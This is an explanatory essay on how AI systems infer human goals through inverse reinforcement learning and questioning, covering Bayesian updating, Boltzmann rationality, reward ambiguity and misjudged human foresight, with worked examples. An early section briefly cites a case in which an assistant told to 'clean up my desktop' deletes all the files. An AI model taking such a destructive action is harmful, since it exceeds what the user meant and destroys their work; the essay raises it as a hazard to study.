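# Conveying human goals to AI systems by demonstration and by question, and the limits of both

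## Goals, reward functions and two ways to convey them

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and elicitation are two ways to convey a goal to an AI system without writing the whole goal down. In IRL, the system observes a person's actions and infers what the person is trying to achieve. In elicitation, the system asks the person questions and infers the goal from the answers. IRL takes its name from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns, largely by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. IRL does the reverse, starting with behaviour and inferring the reward that would explain it.

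Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on controlling AI systems, describes a plan that combines the two methods. The system observes what the user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and then tries to make things better by those preferences, perhaps while asking clarifying questions. Part of the plan's appeal is that researchers can already build and test such systems.

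### What an instruction leaves out

The obvious alternative is to tell the system what to do. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives "Book a flight to New York next weekend within my budget" as a typical request to an AI agent. The sentence fixes a destination and, roughly, a date and a price. It leaves open whether the user would accept a departure at five in the morning, how much more they would pay for a shorter journey, and whether the budget has to cover a suitcase. A wrong guess can do more harm than an inconvenient flight. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes a case in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The words allow that reading, and the user didn't think to rule it out.

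Language models fill many such gaps by themselves. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising on trips and describing products, twenty for each task. They wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's requirements, then checked whether the output also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement nearly every time. The models did far better on formatting conventions (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in some circumstances (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. The share is probably higher today, because the three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini) are now well behind the best, and the stronger ones among them guessed more of the unstated requirements.

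Better guessing has a limit, though, because two travellers can type the same sentence and want different flights. Longer prompts did not solve the problem in that experiment either. As the team added more requirements to one prompt, accuracy on them fell by as much as 19%, and some requirements conflicted with one another.

People also would not think to write down much of what they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, uses the term "background desiderata" for standards that a user holds but might not mention even when asked about final goals. A programmer who wants a bug fixed probably also wants the program to stay in the same programming language. The system has to learn these unwritten standards from what the person does or says, so it needs some way to represent a goal.

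### From a goal to a reward function

In its simplest form, a goal is a set of acceptable end states. If a resident wants a household robot to put away two glasses that are on a table, the set contains one state, in which both glasses are whole and in the cupboard. A goal written this way only distinguishes success from failure. Leaving both glasses on the table and breaking both on the floor count equally as failures, although hardly anyone would call those outcomes equally bad.

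A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, so that a higher total means the goal is better served. For the resident, it might assign 10 when both glasses reach the cupboard, −30 when they break, and 0 otherwise.

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. "While there are glasses on the table, carry them one at a time" is a policy for the robot, and so is "carry them together eight times out of ten". A reward function measures how good the results are, and the central problem in this subject is getting from a reward function to a policy or the reverse.

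Researchers connect them with a Markov decision process. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a starting distribution, a reward function and a discount rate. "Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The kitchen has four states: both glasses on the table, one on the table and one in the cupboard, both in the cupboard, and both broken. It has two actions, carrying one glass and carrying both. Suppose a single glass always arrives safely, while a pair arrives safely with probability 0.9 and breaks with probability 0.1.

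The discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much a delayed reward counts. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ once more, so the total for a run, called the return, is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Carrying both glasses at once has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6. Carrying them singly earns nothing on the first trip and 10 on the second, which is worth 10γ. With γ = 0.9 that comes to 9, and two careful trips are best. With γ = 0.5 it comes to 5, and the resident should take the risk. The reward function is the same in both cases and only the patience differs.

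An observer who sees the resident pick up both glasses cannot tell from that action alone whether the resident has an unusual preference or has made an ordinary misjudgement. The resident may be impatient, or may be patient, with γ = 0.9, but believe that a pair of glasses breaks only once in a hundred trips. On that belief, carrying both is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6, which is more than 9.

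### Behaviour models and Bayesian updating

The observer needs a behaviour model, an assumption about how a person's goal produces the person's actions or answers. Skalse and Abate treat it as a function that maps a reward function to a policy. An IRL algorithm inverts this function by looking for a reward function that would have produced the observed policy. The simplest behaviour model is that people act optimally. A popular, less strict model is Boltzmann rationality, in which people make random mistakes but are exponentially more likely to choose better actions. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour and correct beliefs about breakage will conclude that the resident is impatient, while a learner whose model allows for misjudged risk will keep both explanations open.

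To keep several explanations open, the learner assigns each a probability and revises it using Bayes' rule. It begins with a prior, its probability for each candidate reward function before it sees anything. The behaviour model supplies the likelihood, the probability of the observed action if a given candidate were true. The learner multiplies the two for each candidate and rescales the results to add up to 1. These revised probabilities are the posterior.

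Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two candidate goals, one in which breakage matters a great deal to the resident and one in which speed matters most. Under its behaviour model, a person who cares a great deal about breakage carries glasses one at a time in 90% of cases, and a person who cares most about speed does so in 30%. The robot then sees the resident carry one glass.

| Candidate reward function | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
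|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakage matters a great deal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Speed matters most | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives the last column. If the resident makes a second trip with a single glass, the posterior from the first trip becomes the new prior, and the probability that breakage matters rises to 0.9.

The update is reliable only if the likelihoods are accurate. If the resident has one arm in plaster, single trips are the only option whatever the resident wants. Both likelihoods should then be 1, and the observation should leave the robot at 0.5. A robot that does not know about the plaster will move to 0.75, and after ten such trips it will be more than 99.99% sure, even though the trips provide no evidence about what the resident wants.

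Answers to questions change the probabilities of the candidate reward functions in the same way as demonstrations. A person's answer to "Would you mind if a glass broke?" is more likely under some candidates than others, and those candidates become more probable. Asking is more practical when a task is hard to demonstrate. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that this is often the case when the robot has many joints to control. The robot can instead present two possible movements and let the person pick the better one.

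### Measuring what the learner does not know

We can use bits to compare how much we learn from a trip to the cupboard and from the answer to a question. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose one person picks a number from 1 to 16 at random, and another has to find it with yes/no questions. Either answer to "Is it above 8?" leaves eight possibilities. Three more questions can cut these to four, then two, then one. Each of the four answers gives one bit.

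Entropy measures the uncertainty itself, also in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

For sixteen equally likely numbers this is log₂ 16 = 4, which matches the four questions. A poor question removes less than one bit on average. "Is it 7?" identifies the number if the answer is yes, but fifteen times out of sixteen the answer is no and fifteen numbers remain, so the average is only about a third of a bit. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that has to find out which of sixteen shelves the resident keeps for glasses, at least if the resident always answers correctly.

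The information from demonstrations can be measured on the same scale. Before the first trip, the robot's two candidates were equally likely, so the entropy was 1 bit. One trip with a single glass reduced the entropy to 0.81 bits, and a second reduced it to 0.47. Under this behaviour model, the two trips together gave the robot about half as much information as one clear answer would have.

### Copying behaviour and inferring the goal behind it

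A robot could also skip the inference and learn to do what the resident does, which is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to take the same action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation. This is useful for tasks like driving, which is easy to demonstrate but hard to specify as a reward function. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to mimic human drivers.

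A cloned policy drifts, however, because a small mistake takes it into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Sun and van der Schaar restate a 2011 theorem that quantifies this. If a cloned policy errs at a rate ε in the situations the expert visited, the best available bound on its expected mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that term equals 100, so the theorem does not rule out a mistake at every step. If the expert also supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches, which amounts to letting the learner ask, the term falls to Tε, or one mistake.

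IRL instead infers a reward function whose pursuit would reproduce the person's behaviour, and then has the system pursue it. As long as nothing in the kitchen changes, a copying robot and a goal-inferring robot may look identical. If the resident moves the cupboard's contents to another wall, the copying robot still carries the glasses to the old spot, as in the recordings, while the goal-inferring robot looks for a route to the new one. If the goal-inferring robot has learned that the resident wants the glasses put away soon and unbroken, it can also outdo the resident when given a padded tray that makes carrying two glasses safe.

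A policy copied from recordings of a person can work in a kitchen much like the original, and one that averages over many recordings may leave out the person's occasional slips. But copying provides no standard for judging whether a departure from the recordings is an improvement. An inferred goal does provide one, but it is not enough by itself. Sun and van der Schaar note that a system that learns only from recordings, and cannot try things out, can have trouble improving on the demonstrator even if it infers a reward.

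The reward function has to be right when the purpose of IRL is to learn what a person wants. Skalse and Abate observe that researchers who use IRL only to imitate an expert can accept a wrong one, provided that it improves the imitation.

### How current AI systems receive their goals

Today's language models get their goals from several sources. Anthropic (2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, in two stages. Pretraining on large and varied datasets gives the model its command of language, and post-training aims to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise presents the company's specification as a target for training and testing. A system prompt then adds standing instructions for a particular product, and the user's request comes last.

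Developers train language models with both demonstrations and questions. Sun and van der Schaar point out that pretraining is behaviour cloning on a vast scale, since the model learns to predict the next piece of text that people wrote. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with a smaller set of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which comes next, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score the chosen answers higher, and developers then train the language model to earn high scores. Sun and van der Schaar count this as a form of IRL because it infers an objective from human feedback. Each comparison is also a question put to a person. Developers rely on comparisons because picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and collecting enough ideal answers would be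 too expensive.

This division of labour is more a matter of practice than of principle. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) derive a reward from demonstrations alone. Their method trains a small classifier to distinguish expert answers from the model's own using a few features, then uses the result as an explicit reward. It improved models both with and without prior supervised fine-tuning.

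Most of this happens before any particular user arrives, and it mainly teaches the model what people in general tend to want. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. Part of the companies' remedy is to have the assistant ask. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants. OpenAI expects ambiguity to become more harmful as models do more on their own. An assistant that can only write text may misread "clean up my desktop" and do no damage, but one with access to the computer can delete the files.

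## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), his definition gives the observer measurements of the agent's behaviour in various circumstances and of what the agent senses, along with a model of the environment. The observer needs the model because it can't infer a goal from an action without knowing what the action leads to. For example, a resident who walks away from two glasses may have lost interest in them, or may be going to another room to get a tray.

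The observer still has to supply a behaviour model. According to Skalse and Abate, the most common models include optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, which is closely related to Boltzmann rationality. The earliest work assumed optimality.

### Rewards under which the behaviour is optimal

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out to describe every reward function that would make an observed policy optimal. In the simplest case, the observer knows the whole policy, which is what the person would do in every state. Under the true reward function, that policy must do at least as well as every alternative.

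This requirement turns into a set of inequalities. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and write a₁ for whatever the person does in each state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁, and let Pₐ be the same table for some other action a. The value V of a state is the expected return from there if the person carries on as observed. It equals the reward in that state plus the discounted value of the next one:

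V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

Here R lists the rewards of all the states, and I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the remaining step. The reward for being in a state is the same whatever the person does next, so the observed action is best exactly when it leads to next states worth at least as much on average, P₁V ≥ PₐV. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* also sets out:

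(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Each row compares the observed action with one alternative in one state. A problem with 100 states and four actions therefore yields 300 inequalities.

A two-state example shows how little the inequalities can constrain the reward function. A resident can be in the house or the garden, can move to either at each step, and always chooses the garden. The inequalities then reduce to R(garden) ≥ R(house). Rewards of 1 for the garden and 0 for the house satisfy this, and so do 100 and 0, or 5 and 4.99. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because every choice is equally good when both states have the same reward.

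Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and broke the tie with heuristics. Among the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities, their method chooses the one under which the observed action beats the next best by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of any reward. It also penalises the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero. Linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, finds the answer efficiently. If the cap is 1 and the penalty is small, the method assigns +1 to the garden and −1 to the house. But the resident never gave any sign of disliking the house, so the −1 comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

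### Matching what the expert achieves

Four years later, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to imitate an expert without identifying the correct reward function. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off speed against following distance, distance from the curb, the number of lane changes and other factors. They remarked that they could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for these factors.

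They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The vector φ(s) describes the state (in the middle lane or not, just collided or not), and w holds the unknown weights. A policy's expected return is then w·μ, where μ contains the expected discounted total of each feature. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a driver who stays in the middle lane forever and never collides has a total of 10 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

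If the distance between the learner's feature totals μ and the expert's is at most ε, their returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector w of bounded size. The learner can therefore try to match the expert's totals without knowing the weights.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. The learner can then match the expert's average feature totals to within ε by picking one of the collected policies at random, with suitable probabilities, at the start of each run.

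Abbeel and Ng also proved how many recordings are enough. With five features and γ = 0.9, by their formula, about 5,300 recorded drives are enough for a 95% chance of coming within 1 point of the expert's return, on a scale where 10 is the highest possible. This worst-case guarantee does not require the expert to be optimal.

The algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward function. The weights it guesses in each pass through the loop are good enough for imitating the expert, but not for learning what the expert cares about.

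### Boltzmann rationality

Both methods infer a single reward function and give no measure of confidence in it. Ramachandran and Amir instead inferred a posterior distribution over reward functions. They illustrated the need for this with a four-state environment in which a person keeps returning to one state, which leads at random to one of three states. High reward in any one of those three would explain the behaviour.

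For the likelihoods, Ramachandran and Amir used the formula that now goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q\*(s, b))

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a in state s. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards. β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks the better action. Dividing by the sum over every available action b makes the probabilities add up to 1. The name comes from physics, where the same formula relates the energy of a state to its probability, and β corresponds to the inverse of temperature.

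Suppose a guest chooses between tea and coffee. Under one hypothesis tea is worth 2 to the guest and coffee 0, and under the other the values are reversed. The choice has no later consequences, so Q\* is just the value of the drink. With β = 1, a tea lover picks tea with probability

e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

and a coffee lover picks tea with probability 0.12. If the observer starts with even priors, one choice of tea raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 0.88. In terms of odds, each choice of tea multiplies them by e², or 7.39. Three choices multiply them by e⁶, which gives about 403 to 1.

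These figures depend heavily on β:

| β | Probability that the guest prefers tea, after one choice of tea | Odds after three choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 20 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 403 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.98 | about 163,000 to 1 |

At β = 0, the guest chooses at random and the observer learns nothing. As β grows, the guest's modeled choices approach perfect optimality, and a single choice becomes nearly conclusive. An observer who sets β too high will therefore become certain too soon.

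Only differences in value affect the probabilities, so values of 12 and 10 give the same predictions as 2 and 0. The formula uses β and the values only as a product, so values of 4 and 0 with β = 0.5 give the same predictions as 2 and 0 with β = 1. An observer who does not know how reliable the guest is therefore cannot tell a strong preference with many slips from a mild one with few.

Multiplying the three likelihoods assumes that the choices are independent. Ramachandran and Amir justified this by supposing that the person follows a policy that does not change over time or with earlier choices. But a guest who brewed a pot of tea and then drank three cups from it made only one choice, so the observer should stop at 0.88. The formula also does not account for people who consistently misjudge in the same direction.

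### What the posterior is good for

The prior encodes what the observer already knows about the kind of goal. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for an observer with no information, a prior that peaks at zero for a world where most states matter little, and one with peaks at both extremes for a task with a few goal states and many indifferent or bad ones. They also showed that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of their own. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior that peaks at zero. They warned against relying on that one answer, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative.

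A system has to choose one policy even when several candidate reward functions remain possible. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss is optimal for the average of the candidates, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After one cup of tea, the average value of tea is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 and that of coffee is 0.24, so the host should offer tea.

Computing the average exactly is hard even with a uniform prior, so they estimated it by drawing samples from the posterior. They tested the method in randomly generated environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of simulated demonstrator. One had learned by trial and error and stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the Bayesian method came closer than Ng and Russell's to the true rewards, and its policies lost less return.

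### Assigning probabilities to whole paths

Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann formula to assign probabilities to the actions available at each step. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this distorts the probabilities of longer plans. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road out of A and split later. The formula gives each road out of A a probability of 50%, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. On the way back from B, the probabilities are different, although the paths are still equally good.

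Ziebart and colleagues gave the probability to the path as a whole:

P(path) = exp(w·f) / Z

The vector f contains the path's feature counts, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and w contains their weights. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. Equally good paths are now equally likely, so each of the three has a probability of one third.

The formula also addresses a weakness in feature matching. When a demonstrator is imperfect, many different mixtures of policies produce the same average feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer one. Ziebart and colleagues applied the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most uncertain distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts. This distribution adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the counts. In a deterministic environment, it has exactly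 the exponential form above. To find the weights, the learner adjusts them until the average feature counts they predict match the demonstrator's. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies as well.

The team tested this on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. They modelled the city as a network of more than 300,000 road segments, described each route by 22 features, and fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips. The model then predicted the route of each of the remaining 7,403 trips from its start and destination.

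On average, the predicted route overlapped with 78.8% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action formula and 72.4% for assuming the fastest route. All the differences were statistically significant, but most of the gain over the fastest-route assumption came from learning the drivers' preferences, and the correction for branching paths added only about 1.5 points.

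Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for environments with chance events, but Ziebart's later maximum causal entropy model handles them directly. In Skalse and Abate's definition of that model, the person maximises expected return plus a bonus for keeping choices varied. A large bonus makes behaviour nearly random and a small one makes it nearly optimal, so increasing the bonus has a similar effect to lowering β.

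### Several goals behind the same behaviour

Even with exactly the right behaviour model and unlimited data, a learner can find several reward functions that explain the behaviour equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares this ambiguity to the way people can have different reasons for doing the same thing.

The extreme case is the reward function that is zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, so a learner that assumes optimality can't rule it out from any behaviour. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can find evidence against it. A guest who cared about neither drink would choose at random, and would pick tea three times in a row with probability 0.125, compared with 0.68 for a guest who values tea at 2.

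Other changes to a reward function are harder to detect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified two that never alter which policy is optimal. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. The other is potential shaping, in which an arbitrary function Φ assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and every move earns the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

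R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Suppose a commuter can travel from home to the office either directly by the main road or by a footpath through the park. The three states are home, the park and the office. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potentials be 2 for home, 10 for the park and 0 for the office, where the trip ends.

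| Move | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to office by the main road | 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 |
| Home to park by the footpath | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | 8 |
| Park to office | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −5 |

Under the original rewards, the main road has a return of 4 and the park route has a return of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. Under the shaped rewards, the returns are 2 and 8 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. Both fall by 2, which is the potential of the starting point. The same happens on any trip, because the potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it, so only the starting potential remains.

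The two columns nevertheless describe different people. One commuter likes the park a little and enjoys arriving at the office from it, while the other loves reaching the park and resents leaving it for work. Both prefer the park route by 1.5, so with β = 1 the Boltzmann formula gives each an 82% chance of taking it on any given morning, and even ten years of watching which route they take would not tell them apart.

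### When ambiguity does harm

As long as the learner only has to plan the same commute, both columns rank every policy in the same order, so a system that pursues either one will serve the commuter equally well.

Skalse and Abate showed that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential shaping, and changes that redistribute reward among an action's possible outcomes without altering its average. Under both the Boltzmann model and the maximum causal entropy model, shaping and redistribution leave the demonstrator's behavior unchanged, while any other change to the reward function alters it. A learner using either model will therefore recover the correct ranking of policies, given enough data and a demonstrator who behaves as the model assumes.

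A learner that assumes perfect behaviour recovers less of the reward function than a Boltzmann learner, which can also learn from mistakes. If a guest offered tea, coffee or water always takes tea, the first learner gets no evidence about whether the guest prefers coffee or water, so it has to guess when the tea runs out. If the guest sometimes picks another drink by mistake, and picks coffee three times as often as water, a Boltzmann learner can infer that coffee is the better second choice. The mistakes are informative only if they follow the Boltzmann formula.

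Ambiguity becomes harmful once the environment changes. Suppose the learner has stored its rewards by situation and action, so that taking the footpath from home is worth 1 in the original column and 8 in the shaped one. The city then reroutes the footpath straight to the office. Both sets of rewards fitted every previous morning equally well, but they now lead to different choices. The main road is better under the original rewards, by 4 to 1, while the footpath is better under the shaped rewards, by 8 to 2, because its reward still includes the value of a park that it no longer reaches.

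Storing the reward by destination avoids this error, but the same average reward can still be distributed differently across conditions. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings. Reaching the park might be worth 1 in any weather, or it might be worth 6 when dry and −4 when wet, which also averages 1. In a season when it rains nine mornings out of ten, the average in the second case drops to −3. The park route is then worth 1.5, and a commuter with those rewards would take the main road.

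The original and shaped rewards can also favour different routes when patience changes. At γ = 0.5, the original rewards give the park route 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, less than the main road's 4, while the shaped rewards still favour the park by 5.5 to 2. A machine that plans with a different discount rate from the person it learned from could therefore choose the wrong route even if nothing in the city changes.

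### Watching the same person in several environments

A change in the environment can make ambiguity about rewards harmful, but behaviour after the change can also resolve the ambiguity. On the first morning after the city reroutes the footpath, a commuter with the original rewards has a 95% chance of taking the main road, and one with the shaped rewards has a 0.25% chance. If the commuter takes the main road, that one trip multiplies the odds in favour of the original rewards by about 385. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that if people follow an entropy-based model, an observer can recover their reward, up to a constant, from their behaviour under two different discount rates or in sufficiently different environments.

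*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) built a learning procedure around such changes. It split the reward into a task-specific part given to the machine and an unknown part that the person brings to every task. Parallel parking, for instance, has an obvious goal, but a car that parks neatly and boxes in its neighbours breaks a rule of good driving that applies to all trips. Amin and colleagues proved that two versions of the unknown part lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant added to every state. The scale can also be identified, because the known task reward serves as a unit of measurement.

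If the machine can design the tasks, it needs very few demonstrations. In one construction, the person can stay in a state or leave it for a reference state worth 0, and the machine adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. A person who stays despite a penalty of 0.3 must value the state at 0.3 or more. Each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state, so it halves the range of possible values for all states at once. If the values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

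Usually the tasks come from outside, and for that case Amin and colleagues counted surprises. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the person's own by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The machine keeps a region of possible reward weights, shaped like a stretched ball, and plans with the weights at its centre. Each surprise rules out half of the region, and the machine then fits the smallest such ball around what remains. The total number of surprises can never exceed

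2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown weights. With ten weights and ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1,065, whether the machine faces two thousand tasks or two million. No method can escape a number that grows at least in proportion to d in the worst case.

The guarantee requires the person to check every proposal and demonstrate optimal behaviour after each mistake. It covers the machine's performance but does not ensure that the machine learns the person's goal. If the same task comes up every day, the machine soon stops making mistakes and then learns nothing more about what the person wants.

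In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) studied a case between these two. The machine cannot invent environments, but it can choose which one from a fixed set the expert will demonstrate in next. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the weight or friction of an object, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

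For each environment, the method calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour there would change if some part of the reward were different. If the behaviour would not change, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part of the reward. The learner first requests demonstrations from each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment whose demonstrations would add the most to what it has already seen.

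Villin and colleagues proved that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, and adding environments affects only the length of the warm-up. A new environment can bring further loss if parts of the reward that matter there were not revealed by any of the old ones, and more demonstrations in the old environments cannot remove this loss.

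They tested the method on small, randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. In some sets, the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in others some were near-duplicates and some were outliers. The table gives the worst loss in return, multiplied by 100.

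| Method | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helped most in the uneven sets, where taking turns wastes demonstrations on near-duplicates. In the last two rows, a reward inferred from one environment carried over to new surroundings worse than the copied behaviour did, although carrying over is supposed to be IRL's main advantage over copying. In these tests, IRL had that advantage only when the demonstrations were varied.

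In a second test, the expert walked through mazes with three goal squares of unknown value, and the learner could choose among 100 mazes. Active choice without a warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking turns did after 100. The active learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that no square it could reach was worth more than another.

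Skipping the warm-up worked best in practice, although the proofs depend on the warm-up. The experiments were small and used environments simple enough to solve exactly, rewards that were weighted sums of known features, and a simulated expert whose β the learner knew in advance. Villin and colleagues show that a wrong value of β adds an error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the optimal behaviour that the learner assumes.

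## How a wrong model of human limits turns mistakes into preferences

A learner with the wrong β misjudges how often people make mistakes. The harm is greater when people make the same mistake every time. A cognitive bound, which is a limit on a person's foresight, attention, memory or knowledge, causes such systematic mistakes. Someone who never plans past Friday will neglect next month's deadline every day this week, and a learner that doesn't account for this limit will become more confident each day that the deadline doesn't matter to them.

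### Random slips and systematic errors

The Boltzmann formula covers only random slips. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action, including its later consequences. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers who train language models on human comparisons usually make the same assumption by fixing a single β, which treats every departure from people's preferences as uniform noise. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) found that Boltzmann models fail when people are systematically suboptimal. They proposed predicting a person's whole policy, so that an odd choice at one step changes what the learner expects at the next.

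People seem to have limited foresight, even in simple tasks. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. A standard IRL method, which assumes unlimited foresight, predicted the next action correctly 54.9% of the time for the pedestrians and 62.9% for the drivers. A model with limited foresight that varied with the situation reached 64.7% and 71.8%. Earlier experiments that the team cites suggest that foresight varies because time pressure can make planning shallower and the prospect of a large loss can stop people from thinking a line of action through.

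### Two doors

Suppose a person chooses between two doors. Door A gives a reward of 1 immediately. Door B gives nothing now but leads to a prize four steps later. The learner knows the layout but not the prize's value to the person, which it considers equally likely to be 10 or 0. The person does not discount later rewards but looks only two steps ahead, and makes random errors with β = 1. Within two steps, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so the person picks A with probability e / (e + 1) ≈ 0.73, whatever the prize is worth.

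| Learner's assumption | Probability of A if the prize is worth 10 | Probability of A if it is worth 0 | Odds that the prize is worthless, after one choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full foresight | e / (e + e¹⁰) = 0.00012 | 0.73 | about 5,900 to 1 |
| Two steps of foresight | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 to 1 |

The learner with the right model correctly learns nothing about the prize, because the person never took the prize into account. The learner that assumes full foresight concludes that the person probably doesn't want the prize, since anyone who valued it at 10 would almost never settle for 1. After a second choice of A, it puts the odds that the person doesn't want the prize at about 35 million to 1.

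Occasional choices of B do not correct the inference. Each B shifts the odds back by a factor of only 3.7, because even someone who thinks the prize is worthless picks B fairly often by accident. When 73% of choices are A, the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion still grow about 400-fold per choice, on a geometric average.

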